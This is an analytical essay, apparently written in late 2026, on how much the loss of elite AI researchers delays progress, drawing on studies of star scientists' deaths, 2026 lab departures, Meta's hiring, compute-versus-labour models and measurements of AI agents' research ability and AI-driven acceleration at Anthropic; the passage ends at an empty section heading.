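The most useful measure of a discoverer's counterfactual impact is how long the discovery would be delayed without them. If the chance that someone else makes the discovery is a constant p each month, the expected delay is 1/p months.

Suppose that five other labs are looking for a method and that each has a 10% chance of finding it in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

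1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% a month

The expected delay is then 1/0.41, or about 2.4 months. If only one lab is looking and its chance is 2% a month, the expected delay is 50 months. The first estimate assumes that the labs succeed or fail independently. If they all wrongly believe the method can't work, the delay could be much longer than 2.4 months.

A researcher's own colleagues can also make the discovery. If they would have needed two more months without the researcher and the nearest rival lab would have needed six, the field gets the discovery about two months late, provided the lab doesn't keep it secret. The researcher may therefore be far ahead of everyone at competing labs and still cause only a short delay by leaving.

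A late discovery doesn't necessarily delay AI as a whole by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1× a year. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, the combined effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 12 each year, or doubling it every 3.3 months. Without an innovation that doubles efficiency, the field would therefore be about 3.3 months behind. If algorithms improve only 1.6× a year, the rate that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found with data and model size held fixed, the setback is about 4.4 months.

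If an innovation comes late, the field mostly recovers once somebody else finds it and labs train new models with it. Any lasting delay comes from later work that depended on the innovation. That delay would probably have been large for the Transformer, because so many researchers spent the following years building on it, and it would have been much smaller for a slightly better optimiser.

The delay from losing a researcher who makes many discoveries depends on whether the discoveries build on one another. Suppose someone makes ten, each a month before anyone else would have. If the discoveries are unrelated, other people can work on all of them in parallel, and each would arrive a month late without the researcher. If each discovery builds on the one before, and the substitutes lose a month at every step, the last one could arrive ten months late.

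## What happened to labs that lost or gained leading researchers?

Nobody can compare what a lab achieved after a leading researcher left with what it would have achieved if the researcher had stayed. Researchers are also more likely to leave a lab that is already struggling, so a bad year after a departure doesn't prove that the departure caused it.

Economists have partly solved this problem for academic science by studying scientists who died early or lost their jobs for political reasons. These losses had little to do with how well the scientists' fields were doing, so what happened to the fields afterward is better evidence of what the scientists had contributed.

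### When star scientists died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The economists measured the effect of each death on the scientist's field in four steps:

1. They took the papers from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory.
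2. They used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same topic, and treated each group of related papers as a small subfield.
3. They matched the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose star had not died.
4. They compared how the number of new papers changed in the two sets of subfields, leaving out any paper that the star had written.

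| Who wrote the papers | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2% (statistically uncertain) |

Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so a modest increase in everyone else's output outweighed the large decline in theirs. Both changes grew over time. Five years after a death, other scientists' extra papers fully made up for the ones that co-authors were no longer writing.

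Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and few came from the star's established rivals. Among scientists who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Papers by non-collaborators increased by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars but by only about 4% after the deaths of the others, which fits this explanation.

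The comparison leaves out the stars' own papers, so it doesn't show that the stars were completely replaceable or that they held their fields back. If everyone else in a subfield publishes 5% more, the subfield may still produce less than it would have if the star had lived.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 star scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger, and the medical school professors who had written papers with them, an average of 47 co-authors per star. After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

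Co-authors who worked on ideas close to the star's had larger declines, as did the co-authors of the most highly cited stars. Co-authors whose star had good connections to funders did not have larger declines. The closest and most recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the rest, and the difference could have been chance. It should have been much larger if the main problem had been the loss of the star's labor on joint projects. *Superstar Extinction* therefore attributes the decline to the loss of a source of ideas that co-authors couldn't replace.

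A 5–8% fall in output across 47 co-authors equals the entire output of two to four average co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The decline in the later study is larger, at 20.7%, probably because it covers only papers in the star's subfields, and co-authors could go on publishing about other things.

### Scholars dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used this difference to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, with data from all German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones, made them less productive.

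This can be reconciled with the studies of star deaths, because department colleagues are often not collaborators. An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of professors' co-authors strongly affected their output, while the quality of their department did not. The abstract of the published paper doesn't repeat the co-author result, so that result deserves less weight. But it agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, which found that the harm depended much more on how close people were in their ideas than on how close they were physically.

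The earlier version also found that the quality of a department's professors was very important for its doctoral students. Waldinger suggests that young researchers depend more on local colleagues because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere.

A department can suffer even if the people who stay are just as productive as before, because it no longer has the work of those who left. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared these dismissals with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings:

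| What the department lost | Fall in its output at first | Did the fall last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its human capital (its scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of its physical capital (its buildings and equipment) | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing scientists initially hurt university departments four times as much as losing the same proportion of their buildings, and the departments never made up for the lost scientists. Good scientists were apparently much harder to replace than laboratories. But the dismissals removed many scientists at once, and the government was driving such people abroad, so departments had few equally good replacements to hire. A frontier lab that loses one researcher, however, can recruit worldwide.

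### From universities to frontier labs

These studies suggest that when a frontier lab loses a leading researcher, it loses that person's work, and close collaborators produce slightly less. Colleagues on unrelated projects should be almost unaffected. A new graduate who was learning from the researcher might be worse off than a senior colleague, as the doctoral students in Waldinger's study were.

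The finding that subfields benefited after a star scientist died is harder to apply to frontier AI. Outsiders could enter those subfields because biologists work in many small, fairly independent groups. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", such as particle physics, in which a few large teams share very expensive equipment. Frontier AI is more like particle physics, because an outsider with a promising idea for training large models usually can't test it properly without a job at a lab that has the necessary computers.

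Something similar could still happen inside a lab. Senior researchers at frontier labs influence which projects get computing power, so they have more direct control over competing ideas than most of the biologists had. If a leader has spent years favouring one approach, their departure may give colleagues a chance to try another. No controlled study has tested this, and the new leader might choose worse projects.

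Compute also matters far more to AI than buildings did to German chemists, so Waldinger's comparison doesn't show that a lab would rather lose a tenth of its computers than a tenth of its researchers.

A dead biologist also stops contributing to biology, whereas most researchers who leave a frontier lab carry on with similar work at another.

### Google's departures in 2026

Google lost several of its best-known researchers in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June, less than two years after the Character.AI deal brought him back. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within two days of Shazeer's departure, according to 虎嗅网's *Hassabis卸任，Jeff Dean离职创业，谷歌的军心散了* (2026).

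On August 5 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after 27 years. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le were joining him. Their new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Dean and Vinyals described themselves online as co-leads of Gemini. Counting Shazeer, Gemini had lost three technical leaders in about two months.

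Google was already falling behind before Jeff Dean left. A new version of Gemini briefly led frontier models in autumn 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic then overtook it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*. The next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June launch date and was still unreleased when Dean left. By July, Gemini had dropped out of the top ten in rankings that emphasised coding and agent tasks, 刘 and 吕 (2026) reported in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*.

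These problems began before Dean's group left, so its departure can't have caused them. The June departures might have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro further, but frustration with the delays might equally have encouraged people to leave. 刘 and 吕 report that people in the industry mostly blamed Google's culture, including strict internal safety reviews and long chains of approval.

Shazeer's time at Google is just as hard to interpret. Google took the lead about a year after he returned, which makes him look very valuable. But he was still there for most of the period in which Google lost that lead, so his presence can't explain both changes.

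Jumper's departure is even less likely to show up in Gemini's results, since he was best known for work on proteins. By then, nearly a quarter of AlphaFold's original core team had left, and Google had moved the others to Gemini, AI for coding, genomics and other projects.

Discovery Loop's four founders also kept their ties to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will provide computing power. If the start-up automates machine learning research, the founders' departure could speed up AI more than staying would have, even if it sets Gemini back.

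### What the fall in Alphabet's shares measured

Alphabet's share price fell by more than 5% at one point on August 5. It closed down 3.8%, a loss of about $175 billion in market value, according to 虎嗅网. 刘 and 吕 report a closing loss of slightly over 4%, or more than $180 billion.

Dividing $175 billion by the four people who left with Dean's company gives about $44 billion each, or 175 times the $250 million package that Meta reportedly gave Matt Deitke, so it would be extraordinary if investors valued the four that highly.

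Investors were also reacting to Google's announcement the same day that Demis Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Some investors may have sold mainly because of the news about Hassabis rather than the news about Dean.

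The announcements may also have made investors suspect that Gemini was in worse shape than Alphabet admitted, because several leaders were leaving a delayed project at once. In that case, the shares would have fallen even if the people leaving were easy to replace. Investors were already nervous, since this was the fourth time in six weeks that AI news had pushed Alphabet's shares down. The company had also just reported negative free cash flow for the first time, because of its spending on infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

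A careful estimate would subtract the overall stock market's movement that day, but it still could not separate Dean's effect from Hassabis's. The $175 billion is also not an upper limit on what investors thought the researchers were worth, because some shareholders may have expected more departures after June and sold early.

Share prices are also a poor guide for someone worried about the pace of AI progress. If investors expected customers to switch from Gemini to ChatGPT, Alphabet would lose value even if AI as a whole advanced just as fast.

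### Gemini 4 after the departures

On October 28, twelve weeks after Dean's announcement, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index that combines the results of many tests of AI models. Artificial Analysis, the independent company that runs the index, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Carbon scored nine points above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time.

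Google could evidently still produce a leading model without Shazeer, Dean, Vinyals or Le. But this doesn't show that the people who left made no difference, because they had probably already done much of their work on Gemini 4. Hassabis named it in his note to staff on August 5, and Kavukcuoglu was already leading its development. A model that comes out in October depends on decisions about data, design and computing power that its developers made many months earlier.

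Google had also kept strong leaders. Constantin writes that Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, had started its deep learning team, and had led the work behind the well-known systems WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. Meta had tried and failed to recruit him in 2025. Hassabis had been gradually handing him daily management of Gemini, and 刘 and 吕 report that Hassabis had considered stepping back for at least a year. Google therefore had time to prepare for at least one of the successions. A lab that loses someone without warning and has no experienced deputy might do much worse.

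Google's spending could also have hidden the effect of the departures. Alphabet expected to spend $195–205 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. Much of that serves Google's customers and other products, but so much computing power also lets Google run more experiments and train larger models. If losing Dean and the others made Google's research 5% less efficient while its compute grew by half, the next Gemini would still be much better than the last.

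Even a serious loss would be hard to detect after so short a time. If the departures slowed Gemini's development by 10%, they would have delayed Google by about eight days over the 12 weeks to October 28. Gemini 4 Carbon could easily have come first with or without that delay. Over a year, the same slowdown would amount to about five weeks, which might be enough to lose first place.

Rankings also change too quickly to show how much the departures mattered. On November 18 Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That ranking doesn't prove that the departures had begun to hurt Google. The generation after Gemini 4 will be a better test, because the people who left will have had little part in planning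 it.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines

The effects of OpenAI's 2024 departures have had longer to appear. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. Chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice-president Barret Zoph all resigned on the same day in September.

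OpenAI kept making progress. It released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in the same month and announced a much stronger successor, o3, in December. But OpenAI's credits for o1 list Sutskever among the "foundational contributors", although he had left four months before its release. The company was still benefiting from his earlier work, and Gemini 4 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

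By late 2026, more than two years after Sutskever left, OpenAI still had one of the two highest-ranked models. The head start he gave his colleagues should matter much less after that long, so this is stronger evidence than Gemini 4 that a large lab can survive losing its chief scientist. His departure could still have done lasting harm. Google overtook OpenAI for a while in autumn 2025, and OpenAI might have stayed ahead if more of its leaders had remained. But it might have fallen behind anyway, since Google has more money and makes its own chips.

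An earlier group of departures probably hurt OpenAI more. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. OpenAI still released ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them. For the field, the departures added another company to the race to build more powerful models.

DeepSeek is a much smaller company, so each loss should matter more. Luo Fuli, who had worked on its V2 model, later joined the phone maker Xiaomi to lead its AI model work. Guo Daya, a core contributor to R1, reportedly left in 2026. DeepSeek took more than a year after R1 to release its next major generation, V4. Losing staff may have contributed to the delay, but so may the work of adapting its software to Huawei's chips and the fact that Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones. 刘 and 吕 still list V4 Flash among the models that attracted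 developers' attention in July 2026. DeepSeek evidently kept enough skilled people to stay competitive, though the departures may have slowed it by an amount outsiders can't measure.

A start-up may depend most on its founders. Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with a group that included Schulman, Zoph, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Tulloch left for Meta that October, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Murati then appointed as chief technology officer Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch.

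Thinking Machines filled its most senior technical vacancy almost at once. When the founders left, the company had released a tool for customising other developers' models but no frontier model of its own, so there is no earlier record for judging how much the departures slowed it down.

Almost everyone named here went on to build AI somewhere else, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens when a researcher stops working on AI. Journalists noticed these cases because the people were famous or the company was in difficulty, so the cases may not be typical of departures by elite researchers.

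### What Meta gained from its hiring

Meta is the clearest example of a lab that tried to buy its way back to the frontier. The superintelligence team it recruited in 2025 released its first model, Muse Spark, about nine months later, in April 2026.

Muse Spark was far better than Llama 4 and came close to the best models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta said its new methods could train a model as capable as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

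That tenfold improvement is too large to be ordinary progress. About a year passed between the two models, and if Meta had kept pace with the field's algorithmic progress of roughly 3–4× a year, it would have needed a quarter to a third as much compute. That leaves a further factor of about 2.5 to 3.3 unexplained.

The new recruits probably account for some of that extra gain. They had worked on leading models at OpenAI and elsewhere, and knew methods that Meta's previous teams had not mastered. But a lab that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders by correcting its own mistakes, and Llama 4 was a weak starting point. Meta was also spending heavily on new data centres and had reorganised its whole AI division. The previous teams might have built a much better model with a second attempt and more computing power.

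Even if the recruits were responsible for all of Meta's improvement, Meta gained much more than the field did, because they mostly helped it do what their former employers could already do. By November 2026 Meta had closed most of its gap with the leading labs, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This is weaker evidence of the researchers' contribution, because Meta can advertise a new product to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

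Meta struggled to keep its recruits. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who had come from OpenAI, went back within weeks. Ruoming Pang reportedly left for OpenAI after about seven months, and Tulloch announced his departure after 11. Meta also lost people who were there long before the hiring campaign. Yann LeCun, who founded its AI research laboratory in 2013, left in late 2025 to start his own company, and Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division that October.

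A recruit who leaves soon can still be worth the money. Meta keeps the code that Tulloch wrote and whatever he taught his colleagues. But a hire's value depends partly on how long they stay, and rivals can usually hire away a researcher who has already left one lab for another.

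## What can labs use in place of a scarce researcher?

When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the number of people with that researcher's experience doesn't change. A lab can depend less on such people by training new researchers, buying more computing power or having AI do some of the research.

### Training new people

Chinese AI researchers use the word "recipe" for the choices behind a successful model, such as its size, the mix of training data and the small tricks that make it work. Much of a recipe is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and seldom write down. 智能涌现 reports that one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $15 million), so a lab won't let beginners run them just for practice.

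Only the largest Chinese technology firms and leading labs train models on 10,000 chips at once, and each gives only a handful of people the experience of directing such a run. A recruiter called York told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Someone in ByteDance's personnel department said the company's list had a few hundred names when it began pursuing core researchers in 2024.

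The two counts roughly agree, but recruiters find people by their record. A deputy who could direct a large run but has never had the chance would probably be in neither count. The figure of 200 is therefore probably closer to the number of people who have led such a run than to the number who could.

DeepSeek's history suggests that new researchers can learn quickly. The company released its R1 model about 18 months after the hedge fund High-Flyer founded it in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his staff were mostly new graduates of leading universities, doctoral interns and people a few years out of university. He added that nobody who worked on the V2 model had come back from overseas. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, examined more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never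 left China to study or work.

Epoch AI cites two DeepSeek inventions as signs of great research taste, or skill at judging which experiments to run and what their results mean. One is GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, and the other is MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, compared with roughly $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek evidently got excellent work from people who were not yet famous or especially expensive.

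DeepSeek's experience suggests that a talented graduate may need only about two years to do research close to the frontier. But its recruits could practise on about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which its parent company, High-Flyer, had bought before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the start-ups that hired clever graduates and failed. Its record therefore shows that hiring talented graduates can work, but not how reliably.

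Two years is also a long time for a lab that has just lost someone. Suppose a departing research leader would have added 10 units of progress a year, and a less experienced deputy adds 6 in the first year, 8 in the second and 10 in the third. Because the deputy learns, the leader is 60% replaceable over the first year but 80% over all three.

A ByteDance employee told 智能涌现 that Seed, the company's AI research division, keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas, so that if a rival hires one whole team, the other can take over. ByteDance therefore pays for more people than it strictly needs, but each of them is easier to replace.

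This didn't give Seed a leader with experience building large language models. Its previous head, Zhu Wenjia, had worked mainly on search, advertising and recommendations, and had not built one before taking charge. Although ByteDance employed hundreds of AI researchers, it went outside the company to replace him in 2025, hiring Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly took eight months to recruit Wu.

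### Buying more computing power

Labs spend most of their research computing power on experiments, not on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Researchers can't work out on paper whether an idea will help a large model, so they have to try it at several sizes and compare it with the existing method. Most ideas fail. Being able to copy competitors doesn't remove the need for experiments. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have much less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, also spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

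Experiment compute can partly replace research taste. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and enough compute to test ten. If it chooses at random, it will find one good idea on average. A researcher whose choices work three times in ten will find three. If the lab had enough compute to test all 100, it would find all ten good ideas no matter who chose the order.

Good research taste is therefore worth most, and extra staff least, when computing power is scarce. If new recruits bring the list to 200 ideas of the same average quality, ten random tests will still find only one that works. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes research taste as a multiplier on the efficiency of compute. It quotes a prediction from the AI 2027 scenario that, without better choices of experiment, faster AI research would run into sharply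 diminishing returns because hardware is limited and experiments take time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that puts numbers on the trade-off between people and computers:

Rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and R is the compute available for research and development. The formula gives these results:

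| Change | Effect on software progress |
|---|---|
| Twice the labour, same compute | 46% faster |
| Same labour, twice the compute | 37% faster |
| Twice as much of both | 100% faster |
| 1% less labour, 1.2% more compute | No change |
| A tenth of the compute, 6.6 times the labour | No change |

The fourth row gives a rough cost of replacing a researcher with compute. For a lab that spends $24 billion a year on research compute, 1.2% more costs about $300 million. If an elite researcher supplied 1% of the lab's research labour, replacing them would take that much extra compute, so paying them $100 million a year would be cheaper. If they supplied 0.1%, the extra compute would cost only about $30 million, and the lab would do better to let them go than to pay them $100 million.

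The exponents are rough assumptions, so these prices could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In the formula, a lab can also trade people for chips more smoothly than it can in real life. As Tadepalli points out, a lab needs chips to test its ideas, so either is of little use without the other. A large supply of new chips also takes a long time to arrive.

The last row of the table bears on whether talent can make up for a shortage of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers whether the smaller labs could keep up through better ideas, and it identifies one advantage they have. They have more reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of compute, while a failed attempt costs a larger lab far more.

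But Epoch AI doubts that this is enough. Richer labs can test more ideas and probably have the best researchers too. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. This record doesn't separate the effects of compute and talent, since ambitious researchers have good reason to join labs with more compute.

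A lab short of both researchers and compute can train its model on the output of a stronger one, which is often called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this makes compute go several times as far, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to a smaller model. Distillation can replace researchers whose job is to catch up with existing models, but not those who look for something no existing model can do.

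### What AI agents can and can't reach

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, cost far less than researchers. A lab can run thousands of copies of an agent, but every copy has much the same limits. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explore the consequences in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares research to picking apples.

Agents pick quickly but can only reach the lower branches. Humans pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is:

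λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

λ (lambda) is the share of apples within the agents' reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts a lab spends on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of spending. The first term is the fruit left on the lower branches, where both can pick. The second is the fruit left higher up, and x_A doesn't appear in it, because no amount of spending on agents will bring those apples down.

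Suppose a research problem has 100 useful ideas, and agents can reach 60 of them. Each week, an agent finds half of the remaining ideas it can reach, while a human finds a tenth of all remaining ideas.

| Ideas found after | One agent | Two agents | One human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30 | 45 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 weeks | 53 | 59 | 27 | 47 |
| 9 weeks | 60 | 60 | 61 | 85 |
| 20 weeks | 60 | 60 | 88 | 99 |

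The agent is far ahead at first, but the human overtakes it in the ninth week. By then, a second agent would add almost no ideas, while a second human would add 24. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that two agents are not as good as two humans, even when one agent is as good as one human.

We can use the same numbers to estimate how replaceable a human is when the lab also has an agent. Working alone for nine weeks, the human would find 61 ideas. Together, the human and the agent would find about 84, and the agent could find 60 of those by itself. Without the human, the lab would therefore lose only about 24 ideas, so the human is 60% replaceable, which matches the share of the 100 ideas that the agent can reach. If agents could reach 90 of the 100 ideas, the human would be about 90% replaceable.

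Evidence from early 2026 fits the idea that AI agents can make only limited contributions to research. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to a small language model's training. Roughly 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train another small model as fast as possible, Muon, a new training algorithm invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each.

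Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents' contribution on such problems equals between a week and a month of a professional's work. They expect agents to do worse in pretraining, where experiments are slow and costly, than in tasks such as improving prompts, where agents can cheaply try many changes. If so, elite pretraining researchers would be among the last people agents replace.

In the model, every human can reach every idea, but people surely differ in which ideas they can reach, too. Several ordinary researchers can do the work of a star who is only faster than they are, but hiring more of them doesn't help if the star finds ideas they never would. The superstar effect also requires that greater numbers can't make up for the star's absence. Few employers can tell in advance which kind a star is.

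Agents also become more capable with each new model, and they have improved quickly since Cunningham and Shetty wrote in April. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured task length by how long a task takes a skilled human, and estimated the length at which AI models have a 50% success rate. In November 2026 that length was up to 27 hours for the best public models, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tests, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who took them.

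### AI's taste in experiments

Those results mostly concern work with a clear goal. If labs compete for elite researchers because of their taste, a more relevant test is whether AI can choose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure this with eight AI research tasks, which included selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They kept taste separate from programming skill:

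1. The model under test proposes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
3. The model interprets the result and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same rules, without AI advice on which experiments to run, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, its compute multiplier is 2.

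Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores have improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's result, and ignoring how much compute a model used, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So models' speed at reaching a good solution is improving faster than their ability to find a better one. The fast agent in the apple-picking model behaves the same way.

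Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something important, so this result doesn't show whether humans are more original.

Other details favour the humans. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check it. Every task also gave participants a reliable score of their progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

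The experts weren't necessarily elite, either. In a normal distribution, the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. A model can beat the best of two or three good researchers and still do worse than someone every frontier lab wants to hire.

TasteVal also gives participants the problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose one. Choosing the problem may be the hardest part of research taste, and models seem weaker at it. In a benchmark from Anthropic, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answers are the preferences of experienced researchers. Other researchers agreed with those answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would score about 50%. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so these percentages are imprecise, and newer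 models may do better.

### How much has AI sped up Anthropic?

Benchmarks use small problems, so evidence from inside a lab is more valuable. METR, the evaluation organisation behind RE-Bench, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

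The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon. By October, AI had therefore greatly increased what Anthropic's staff could do, without replacing the people in charge of the most important work.

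Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in research labour:

1. Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.
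2. Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If they matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra compares this kind of speedup to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Ten times as many employees would get less done than that, because they would have to coordinate with one another, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

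Tadepalli disputes the second step. A lab whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but R&D compute is a different budget. If Anthropic increased R&D compute in proportion to the extra labour, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

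Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress triples if labour and experiment compute both triple. AI would then have supplied enough extra labour to triple the researchers' output, rather than multiply it by nine or ten.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". It also mentions the main weakness in Tadepalli's argument, that extra compute may become more expensive as a lab uses more of it. In that case, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the acceleration.

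Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much compute Anthropic gave its researchers. The company has begun to publish figures on how it divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. On either account, AI has done more for Anthropic's research than any plausible amount of recruiting could have in the same year.

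### Will AI replace elite researchers or multiply what they do?

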